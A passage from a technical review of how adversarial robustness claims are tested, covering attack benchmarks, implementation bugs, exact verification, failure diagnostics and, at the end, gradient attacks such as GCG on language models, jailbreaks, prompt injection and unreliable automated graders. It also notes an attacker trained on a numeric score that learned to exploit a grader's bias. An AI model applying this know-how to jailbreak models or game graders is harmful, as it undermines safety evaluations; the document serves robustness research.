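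Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient and none uses a fixed step size. Only a few use Adam or momentum. This agrees with the tuning results for FMN, where a shrinking step mattered more than the choice of optimiser, but it is weaker evidence because the attacks in the benchmark differ in many other ways.

The averages hide large differences between networks. On CIFAR-10, targeted APGD and FAB had these scores:

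| CIFAR-10 network | Targeted APGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Certified defence | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 94.7 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8 | 98.4 |

FAB came within two points of targeted APGD on three networks and beat it on a fourth, but it failed almost completely on the k-winners-take-all network.

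That network also shows the limits of pooling. Targeted APGD's score of 94.7 means only that the other attacks did little better. If none of the attacks in the pool can find a network's adversarial examples, the pooled curve stays too high and every attack looks better than it is. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues used to break a network of this type computed 20,000 gradients for each step, more than the 2,000 passes AttackBench allows for a whole run. A high optimality score is most informative on an ordinary network, where very different attacks had a fair chance of succeeding.

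### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software sometimes affected the score more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0 for ℓ∞ changes in the Adversarial Library package, but only 39.1 in its original code. For ℓ2 changes, the scores were 95.9 and 36.2. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while the library uses the DLR loss by default.

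The choice of loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, the original code averaged 97.5 and the library version 96.2, so the version with cross-entropy was slightly ahead. Croce and Hein's comparison of the two losses, which measured robust accuracy at a fixed ε, favoured DLR, but by too little to suggest a collapse like the one on ImageNet. Some other difference in the code, or in how it ran on ImageNet, probably contributed.

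A third version of APGD, from the ART library, scored only 77.5 for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 because it makes five restarts by default instead of one. More restarts usually help, but here they used up the budget before the search could try smaller values of ε. The low score is a result of the benchmark's design and doesn't show that restarts weaken APGD at a fixed ε.

TorchAttacks, another library, had a more serious problem. When its APGD received CIFAR-10 images in batches, it made one forward pass and computed no gradients. Even with no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded only 5.2% of the time on the undefended network, while working versions reached 100%. The same code matched the best implementations, with a score of 98.5, when given one image at a time. A developer who ran into this fault while testing a defence would see almost no loss of accuracy and might mistake that for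 robustness.

AttackBench nevertheless gives the batched version scores of 56 to 66, although an attack that finds nothing should score 0 under the formula. The benchmark's low scores therefore need to be read more cautiously than its high ones.

These differences make many published comparisons between attacks hard to trust. New attacks often beat older ones by only a point or two of robust accuracy, and a gain that small could come from a poor implementation of the older attack or a default setting that doesn't suit the test. A comparison is more convincing if it uses the best available implementation of the older attack and counts passes through the network rather than iterations, because some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack make two backward passes per iteration where others make one.

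### Computing the answer exactly

A verifier checks, for each image, whether S(x) contains any input that the classifier gets wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses this question as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

Most of a typical network is linear already. The main exception is the ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a ReLU has input x, output y, and an input range from l (below zero) to u (above zero). Tjeng and colleagues add a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and require that

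y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The program also contains the limits on each pixel and the condition that some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. The solver either finds values that satisfy all the conditions, including the pixels of an adversarial example, or proves that none exist.

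Once every switch is set, only linear conditions remain, and these are easy to solve. But k switches have 2^k possible settings, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers can often still find an answer because most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every input in the ball. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 could be either on or off at ε = 0.1. For more than 95% of the test images, the solver reached an answer without trying different settings for any switch.

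Branch-and-bound handles the remaining switches. The verifier computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over the other classes. If the bound is positive, the image is safe. If not, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance by assuming one ReLU is on in the first half and off in the second, and computes a new bound for each half.

Suppose the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs compute max(δ, 0) and max(−δ, 0). The true class leads by 1.5 minus their sum. Each ReLU can reach 1, so a simple calculation bounds the sum by 2 and the lead by −0.5, which is too low to prove the image safe. If the verifier treats positive and negative δ separately, one ReLU is zero in each case and the other is at most 1. The lead is then always at least 0.5, which proves the image safe.

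Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. The first ReLU is bounded above by the line (1 + δ)/2 and the second by (1 − δ)/2. These lines add up to 1 for every δ, so the lead is at least 0.5. Linear bounds of this kind are the basis of α,β-CROWN, which placed first of seven verifiers in a competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN computes the bounds on a graphics processor, splits the problem where they are too loose, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

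α,β-CROWN also uses gradient ascent, to tighten its bounds. As in an attack, the ascent may stop too early, but here the only result is a looser bound, which may leave a safe image undecided.

### What PGD missed on MNIST

A verifier can also save time by stopping after the first set of bounds. The share of images it proves safe, usually called certified accuracy, is then a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the accuracy that remains under an attack is an upper bound.

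Tjeng and colleagues found exact answers for four small MNIST networks with the same architecture. Each network was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss for a different ε.

| ε | Certified accuracy, older method | True robust accuracy | Accuracy left by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
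| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD came closer to the true worst case than the older certificates in every row, but its error grew from 0.3 percentage points to almost 10. Among the images that the network classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

Most of the missed images had their nearest adversarial example close to the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues measured this by running PGD once from a random start on each image and grouping the images by the exact size of the smallest successful change. PGD nearly always succeeded when that change was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. If the nearest adversarial example is just inside the edge, few starting points in the ball lead PGD to it.

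They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside ε, where PGD often fails to find them. The network would then appear robust when it isn't. A defence built in good faith could have the same problem to a lesser degree, because training that pushes adversarial examples away from an image may leave many of them just inside ε.

The attack was ordinary PGD from 2017. APGD, better losses and targeted runs would probably find some of the adversarial examples it missed, so the table doesn't measure the error of today's best attacks. It does show that a widely used attack can overestimate robust accuracy by almost ten points on a small network whose gradients nobody had tried to hide.

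### Broken, proved safe and undecided

Exact methods don't always finish. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image, which left some images undecided. The table shows six more of their networks. "Broken" includes images that the network misclassified without any change to the image.

| Network | ε | Accuracy left by PGD | Broken | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
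| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 9.74% | 90.26% | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.90% | 4.21% | 92.79% | 3.00% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained for a different kind of proof | 0.1 | 88.49% | 14.36% | 69.19% | 16.45% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, trained for proofs | 0.3 | 80.30% | 24.12% | 75.81% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained for proofs | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.84% | 49.80% | 0.36% |
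| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for proofs | 8/255 | 23.48% | 77.29% | 22.40% | 0.31% |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. The exact error depends on the undecided images.

A network is harder to verify when more of its ReLUs are undetermined, meaning they can be either on or off, and this matters more than the network's size. The solver settled almost every image for the residual network, which has 107,496 ReLUs, but failed on about a sixth of the images for the network with one hidden layer, which has only 500. The small convolutional network in the second row has the same architecture as the four in the previous table. At ε = 0.1, the version with adversarial training had 546 undetermined ReLUs per image and took an average of 136 seconds per image, while the version trained for proofs had 121 and took 3.5 seconds.

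Of the 10,000 test images, 372 were undecided on the network with one hidden layer because this solver ran out of time, although another verifier had already proved them safe. Combining results for each image therefore gives a better answer with verifiers, as it does with attacks. Small changes to the network can also help. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, the undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose by only 0.04 points.

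Depending on the solver, an exact method can run out of time and be a weaker attack than PGD. On the small network trained for proofs at ε = 0.1, a commercial solver decided every image and found 4.38% misclassified or vulnerable. PGD found 4.11%. GLPK, a free solver, found only 3.50% and left 3.80% undecided.

### How much smaller the smallest change can be

An attack's error can also be measured by the size of the changes it needs. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from adversarial examples found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and looked for closer ones with Reluplex, a verifier that determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of the original input. They ran Reluplex at different distances to find the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

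The experiment used ten MNIST images and aimed each at all nine wrong classes, for 90 cases. The network had only 72 hidden units, but Reluplex finished just 38 of the ℓ∞ cases on the ordinary network and 81 on a version with adversarial training. In the finished cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 against a true minimum of 0.038 on the first network, and 0.211 against 0.193 on the second. The average improvement over the attack's distance was about 12% on both networks.

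Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. The average result looks good, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. In those cases, the attack had started in the wrong direction and settled at a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the attack hardly helped, but a small step towards the known minimum was enough to correct this. An attack that did badly on an image for one target class often did badly on the same image for others.

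Overestimating the distance changes robust accuracy only when an image's true minimum is within ε and the attack's estimate is above it. At ε = 0.3, an attack that finds a change of 0.11 when 0.10 would be enough still breaks the image. But if the true minimum is 0.28 and the attack finds only 0.31, the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust. The effect of the same 12% error can therefore range from almost none to large, depending on how many of a network's images have a true minimum just below ε. This fits the pattern that Tjeng and colleagues found with PGD.

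On the 35 cases where the exact calculation finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can overturn that result for those cases, whereas a stronger attack could overturn a result based on attacks alone.

### Does the evidence carry over to large networks?

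Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. The 2025 competition included CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and an ImageNet network with 138 million, though some of the tests on the largest network allow only one pixel to change. A tool earned ten points for each correct proof or valid adversarial example and none if it ran out of time, and it lost 150 points for each wrong answer.

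The heavy penalty reflects how much easier it is to check an adversarial example than a proof of safety, which requires trusting the verifier's mathematics and code. When two tools in the competition disagreed about an image, the organisers accepted that it was vulnerable only if the tool claiming so produced a working adversarial example.

The share of problems solved in such a competition doesn't estimate a network's robust accuracy, because the people who propose the problems often choose hard ones. For two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image that a quick verifier could easily prove safe. They then kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. There was a substantial number of images that neither method could settle, even though the networks had only two or three layers and fewer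 than 80,000 parameters, and ε was 1/255, an eighth of the usual value.

The networks whose worst case is known almost exactly are also much less accurate than the ones people want to evaluate. The CIFAR-10 residual network classifies only 27% of unaltered images correctly, while the leader on RobustBench in April 2026 reached 94%. Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove keeps most of its ReLUs in a fixed state within the ball, so the network is closer to linear there. That should help gradient attacks as well as verifiers, so PGD's errors could be smaller on these networks than on others of similar size. But PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images that the MNIST network at ε = 0.4 had classified correctly, even though fewer than 4% of that network's ReLUs were undetermined.

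PGD's error on a small MNIST network can't be used to estimate its error on a large network trained on photographs. The cause of the error is more likely to carry over, because any network can have adversarial examples near the edge of the perturbation ball that PGD reaches from only a few starting points. For the leading networks, the evidence that attacks miss little is that different attacks agree, but they could all miss the same examples. Running a modern ensemble such as AutoAttack on networks whose exact worst case is known would show how often that happens, at least on networks that verifiers can handle.

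## How should a robustness claim be tested?

Verifiers can't handle most of the networks that people want to evaluate, so an evaluator usually has no true answer to compare an attack's result with. But the evaluator can still test the attack by looking for results that a working attack can't produce. If one appears, the robustness figure is unreliable, whether or not the defence is good.

### Results that a working attack can't produce

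The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues collect many such checks. The simplest is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker can then replace an image with a picture of something else, so a working attack must succeed on every image. Smaller changes also limit how robust a defence can be. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the nearest image of another class is below 9, so no defence can have a median robustness greater than that.

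Accuracy must never rise as ε grows, since a larger ball contains every input in the smaller one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve rises anywhere, or levels off above zero, the attack is faulty.

An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one, because it can take the same first step and then improve on it. When it doesn't, the guidelines suggest plotting the loss at each iteration for a single image. If the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step may help.

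An attack that uses gradients should also beat one that doesn't, because it has more information. The evaluator should compare the two image by image, since averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. The simplest gradient-free attack is random search, for which the guidelines suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. They also recommend an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label, because a defence is unlikely to disrupt it by accident.

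Finally, the evaluator must check that more computation no longer changes the result, by doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds on more images and by trying at least ten random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, although some attacks have needed a million. They see little reason to stop at 100, because almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

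The guidelines also suggest trying the attack on easier targets. The evaluator can fix a defence's randomness to a single draw, or remove a protective component that the defence adds. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, because nobody claims that the weakened network is robust.

### How a weak attack can pass

In the earlier three-class example with one input, an attack can pass several of these checks and still miss the adversarial example on the left. A run that starts on the right stops at +1, the edge of the ball, without success. Doubling its steps changes nothing, and removing the ball's limit lets it continue past +1.25 and succeed.

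Resisting a one-step attack proves little, because many defences that aren't robust resist FGSM almost completely. Resisting a gradient-free attack can be just as uninformative. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, tuned PGD with one start outperformed SPSA, yet PGD with 10,000 starts succeeded on most of the images where one start had failed.

A result can also stop changing because the attack has stopped working. Seven attacks using the cross-entropy loss gave exactly the same result on the network by Atzmon and colleagues because the gradient had mostly vanished. An evaluator could mistake that agreement for convergence.

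Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't.

### Six signs of failure inside an attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates this kind of checking with six indicators measured on the attack itself. Each indicator points to a fault and a remedy.

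| Indicator | When it appears | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A component has no useful derivative, or the computation is numerically unstable | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 points within 0.001 of the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Noisy gradients | Average over random draws or nearby points |
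| Silent success | An earlier point fooled the classifier, but the final one doesn't | The attack returns its last point | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss changed by at least 1% of its full range in the last ten steps | Too few steps or a poor step size | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute network but not the real defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
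| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | The search gets stuck in a bad region | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and TorchAttacks. Recording each success as it happens, as in the PGD procedure described earlier, avoids this fault.

The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator measures the first two indicators on ten images before the main attack, because running the full attack with useless gradients would waste time. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, then repeats the attack on any affected images. If the attack still fails without an explanation, the evaluator runs it on ten images with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A program can apply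 several of the remedies, but a person usually has to adapt the attack to the whole defence or find a better loss.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. They reproduced the original attack, corrected the faults that the indicators revealed and ran it again.

| Defence | Original attack | Corrected attack | Indicators for the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
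| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
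| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

Some corrections were simple. The ensemble's designers had used only ten steps of PGD, and 100 were enough to break it. For defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident answers, Pintor and colleagues computed the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities. The original attacks on the two detectors, in the fifth and last rows, had not normalised the gradient before taking a step.

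An undefended network and an adversarially trained one served as controls. PGD reduced their accuracy to 0% and 48%, respectively, and neither attack triggered an indicator. But other researchers had already found the faults in every evaluation except that of deep neural rejection, so this wasn't a blind test.

The results for k-winners-take-all show how indicators that remain after the corrections can be useful. Two still appeared for some images, which suggested that the attack could be stronger. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken a network of this type almost completely by averaging over ten times as many nearby points.

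The diagnosis is still necessary with APGD. On the detector in the fifth row, APGD left 3% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss but 68% with the DLR loss, because the DLR attack couldn't avoid rejection by the detector. On k-winners-take-all, it left 35% with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR.

The indicators can also cast doubt on figures that may be nearly right. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more defences, five of them from RobustBench, and found that it failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. On the five RobustBench networks, it failed on two to five of the ten images tested. They called all six evaluations unreliable. Yet later attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures by only a fraction of a point. An attack that fails far from the original image has a real weakness in its search, but that weakness may hardly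 matter when the perturbation is limited to a small size.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that every image has an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works as follows:

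1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the ball, and others exactly at distance ε from the image.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class, and the points at distance ε in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the original ones.
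5. Run the attack on the modified network. Every point at distance ε is an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one.
6. Run a random search with about as many queries as the attack used.

The random search's success rate indicates how hard the test is. If the random search succeeds on only 5% of images, a 92% success rate for the attack means that it can follow this network's gradients to a target that is hard to find by chance, but the same result is very little evidence of this if the random search succeeds on 90%.

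A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test, because an adversarial example must fool the classifier without the detector rejecting it. In the regular version, the planted examples are points that the detector accepts. But the detector may accept almost everything in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find one. An attack must take the detector into account to pass both versions.

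Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke those defences too. They describe all thirteen original evaluations as weak, so the test missed two.

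A defence can be compared to a theorem, and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. But critics of a defence usually have to produce adversarial examples before anyone accepts their criticism. The planted test lets them reject an evaluation with much less work, though the defence might still be robust.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The modified network has only two classes, so the test can't detect an attack that keeps moving towards the wrong class when there are many. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss also rank points in the same order, so the test can't expose one of the main faults of cross-entropy. And the planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than the few that remain in a well-trained network.

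### Following the attack step by step

The steps an attack takes might also help show how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a single-author study from August 2026, recorded every step of PGD on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of greyscale clothing pictures. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, the study ran the attack once, for 20 steps, on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

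| Training | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The paper notes that the two adversarially trained networks have similar loss curves even though their robust accuracies differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so their similarity is unsurprising.

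Consistent gradient directions aren't a sign of robustness. The study measured how well successive gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, yet the second network was more robust.

The study found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually misclassified images at the first step, while the network trained at ε = 0.2 classified many correctly through all 20 steps. This separation is partly true by definition, because the share of images classified correctly at every step is the robust accuracy under that run. The results also come from one dataset and one small architecture. They support using these curves to find faults in an attack, but not to replace robust accuracy.

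### How much can software do?

*AUTO-ART*, which Talluri released in April 2026, combines many attacks with a quick screening stage. This stage checks for masked gradients using three signals: the average size of the gradient, the gap between attacks that use gradients and those that don't, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. It flags a network when at least two signals exceed their thresholds.

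Talluri reports that his screening detected 92% of cases of gradient masking, but the test included only 12 known cases, and he had chosen the threshold for gradient size to reach that rate. The screening also flagged two of ten RobustBench networks, but there was no independent evidence that their gradients were masked. Because the gradient signal triggers when the average gradient is large, it would miss a defence that rounds its input and so reduces the gradient to zero.

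The screening also ranks networks without attacking them, by comparing the distances between classes in each network's internal features with the spread within each class. Talluri's published scores put 42 of the 45 pairs of networks in the same order as AutoAttack did. The networks in the other three pairs differed by only about half a point in robust accuracy. The score may help an evaluator decide which networks to examine first, but it isn't an upper bound on robustness, because it doesn't come from adversarial examples.

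An AI agent could in principle do more by reading a defence's paper, studying its code and designing an attack specific to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark of 75 defences. An agent based on a large language model gets a description of each defence and its code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark can score the result automatically by running the classifier on the altered images.

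Twenty-four of the defences come from a self-study course, whose creators rewrote published methods to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 are real research code. The team found them by searching almost all of 612,495 papers and narrowing them to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code didn't work after a few hours of effort, which left 46 papers.

In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them, but only 54% of the course defences. Success on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code. These figures don't apply to the far more capable models released since.

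Some of the defences had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. The team considered this a minor problem, because success rates stayed low and giving the agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve them. They also cautioned that breaking a benchmark version of a defence doesn't prove that the original method fails, since some versions may be simplified or have poor settings. An agent's failure to break a defence doesn't show that the defence is robust either, for the same reason that a failed PGD run doesn't.

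### A worked example

Suppose a team adds a step to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before classification. The team claims at least 55% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 against an attacker who knows the whole defence. They ran 20 steps of PGD on the network without the rounding step, then gave the altered images to the complete defence, which classified 640 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images correctly. An independent evaluator could test the claim as follows. All the results are invented for illustration.

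1. **Fix the claim.** Record the threat model, freeze the network's weights and keep the same 1,000 images.
2. **Check the gradients on ten images.** They are all zero, so the evaluator uses BPDA to pass the gradient through the rounding step unchanged.
3. **Plant adversarial examples around 100 images.** The repaired attack finds them for 97 images and random search for four, so the attack is ready for use.
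4. **Run the basic checks on those 100 images.** PGD beats FGSM, succeeds on every image without a limit and breaks more images as ε grows.
5. **Attack all 1,000 images.** Start with attacks that need little computation, and run each new attack only on the survivors.
6. **Stop by a rule chosen in advance.** Here, the evaluator stops once doubling the steps, doubling the starts and trying a different kind of attack together break fewer than five more images.

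| Attack | Budget per surviving image | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 850 |
| The team's own attack | 20 steps | 640 |
| PGD on cross-entropy, with BPDA | 100 steps | 552 |
| PGD on the margin loss, with BPDA | 100 steps | 531 |
| AutoAttack, with BPDA | Standard settings | 509 |
| Targeted APGD, nine classes, five starts each | 4,500 steps | 505 |
| The same, with twice the steps | 9,000 steps | 504 |
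| The same, with twice the starts as well | 18,000 steps | 503 |
| Square Attack, ten restarts | 50,000 queries | 503 |

The last three attacks broke only two more images, so the evaluator stops and reports 50.3%. This stopping rule limits effort and doesn't prove that the remaining images are safe. If AutoAttack's gradient-free part had broken many images that its gradient attacks missed, the evaluator would have returned to step 2 before using more computation.

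Sampling error matters when the evaluator draws conclusions beyond these 1,000 images. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The result is about three standard errors below the claimed 55%, so an unlucky sample of images is unlikely to explain the gap. Sampling error does not affect the fall from 640 images to 503 within this test, because the evaluator has an adversarial example for each of the 137 images.

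Small differences between defences are harder to judge. If one defence scores 50.3% on 1,000 images and a second scores 52.5% on a different 1,000, the second's lead of 2.2 points is no larger than the standard error of the difference. Testing both on the same images can reduce this error. For example, if the second defence resists attacks on 60 images where the first fails, and fails on 38 where the first resists, the lead is still 2.2 points but its standard error is about one point. Using all 10,000 test images would reduce the standard error of each accuracy to 0.5 points. The second defence also needs an equally thorough evaluation, because neither of these steps corrects for a weaker attack on it.

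The evaluator should publish the accuracy on unaltered images, a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and the settings of every attack with the reasons for choosing them. If a defence can reject images, the evaluator should also report how often it rejects unaltered ones. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the trained network and its code, ideally with a single command that classifies an image using the complete defence. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

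The evaluator should also release the adversarial images and a list of which attacks broke each original image. Others can then verify every success, and anyone with a new attack can start with the 503 images that no attack has broken.

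## Do gradient attacks give reliable estimates for language models?

Tests of image classifiers rely on small changes to the input, an agreed limit on the size of those changes, and errors that anyone can recognise. None of these applies straightforwardly to large language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and write a reply by predicting one token after another.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, and a low rate corresponds to high robust accuracy.

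### From pixels to tokens

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But only some embeddings correspond to real tokens, so an attack that took a small PGD step and then projected to the nearest token would usually get back the token it started from.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on text, uses the gradient only to shortlist token substitutions. If g is the gradient at one position, e the current token's embedding and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, the predicted change in the loss is g · (e′ − e). The attack then runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.

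The prediction treats the loss as linear between the current token and its replacement, whose embeddings can be far apart. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the current token is at 0 and the attack is maximising x − 0.6x². The gradient at 0 is 1, so a token at 2 has a predicted gain of 2, but choosing it lowers the value by 0.4. A token at 0.5 has a predicted gain of only 0.5, but choosing it raises the value by 0.35.

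Checking the shortlist takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG uses 500 steps with 512 queries each to choose 20 tokens. Those 256,000 queries cover a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Optimisation-based methods also seem to be less effective on larger and newer models, according to work by Hofer and colleagues (2026) cited in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

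An evaluator who has the weights can avoid the problem by changing the embeddings directly or, if the model accepts images, by changing the pixels. PGD can then take small steps, as it does on a classifier. Altered images are inputs that a real user could submit, but altered embeddings may not correspond to any text anyone could type, so a successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a text attack exists. In either case, the evaluator still has to choose a loss and judge the model's reply.

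### Why a fixed reply makes a poor loss

No formula gives the harmfulness of a reply, so a gradient attack needs a surrogate loss. The usual choice is the likelihood of one fixed reply, often a short opening that agrees to help. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a workaround for the lack of a clear objective. The following invented figures for two prompts show how it can mislead an attack:

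| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fixed opening | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of harm after that opening | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of harm after any other opening | 0% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a harmful reply | 3% | 27% |

An attack that maximises the likelihood of the opening would choose prompt A, although prompt B is nine times as likely to produce a harmful reply. This surrogate, like cross-entropy on a classifier, can be highest at the wrong point. The attack also resembles a targeted attack that tries only one target. An evaluator can target all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but can't list every harmful reply a language model could give.

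One later attack, GCG-REINFORCE, runs the model and uses a grader's judgements of its replies in the optimisation. This is closer to the real goal, but the attack may then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained an attacker with a numerical score as its reward. Against one defence, the attacker learned to raise the score through a known bias of language models, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

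### Errors in both directions

When PGD fools an image classifier, the altered image is proof that the attack worked. With text, the evaluator needs a grader, usually another language model, to decide whether the reply is harmful. If the grader flags a harmless reply, the evaluator wrongly counts the attack as a success. Measured robustness can therefore be too low as well as too high, so it is no longer an upper bound on true robustness.

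*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the judgments of four automated graders with 6,642 human-checked labels, on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, and the main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful, and a grader flags those 50 along with 50 harmless ones. The grader is right about 95% of all the replies but only half of those it flagged. The finding therefore doesn't show that graders are near chance in general. It is still a problem for robustness tests, because in this example the reported success rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%.

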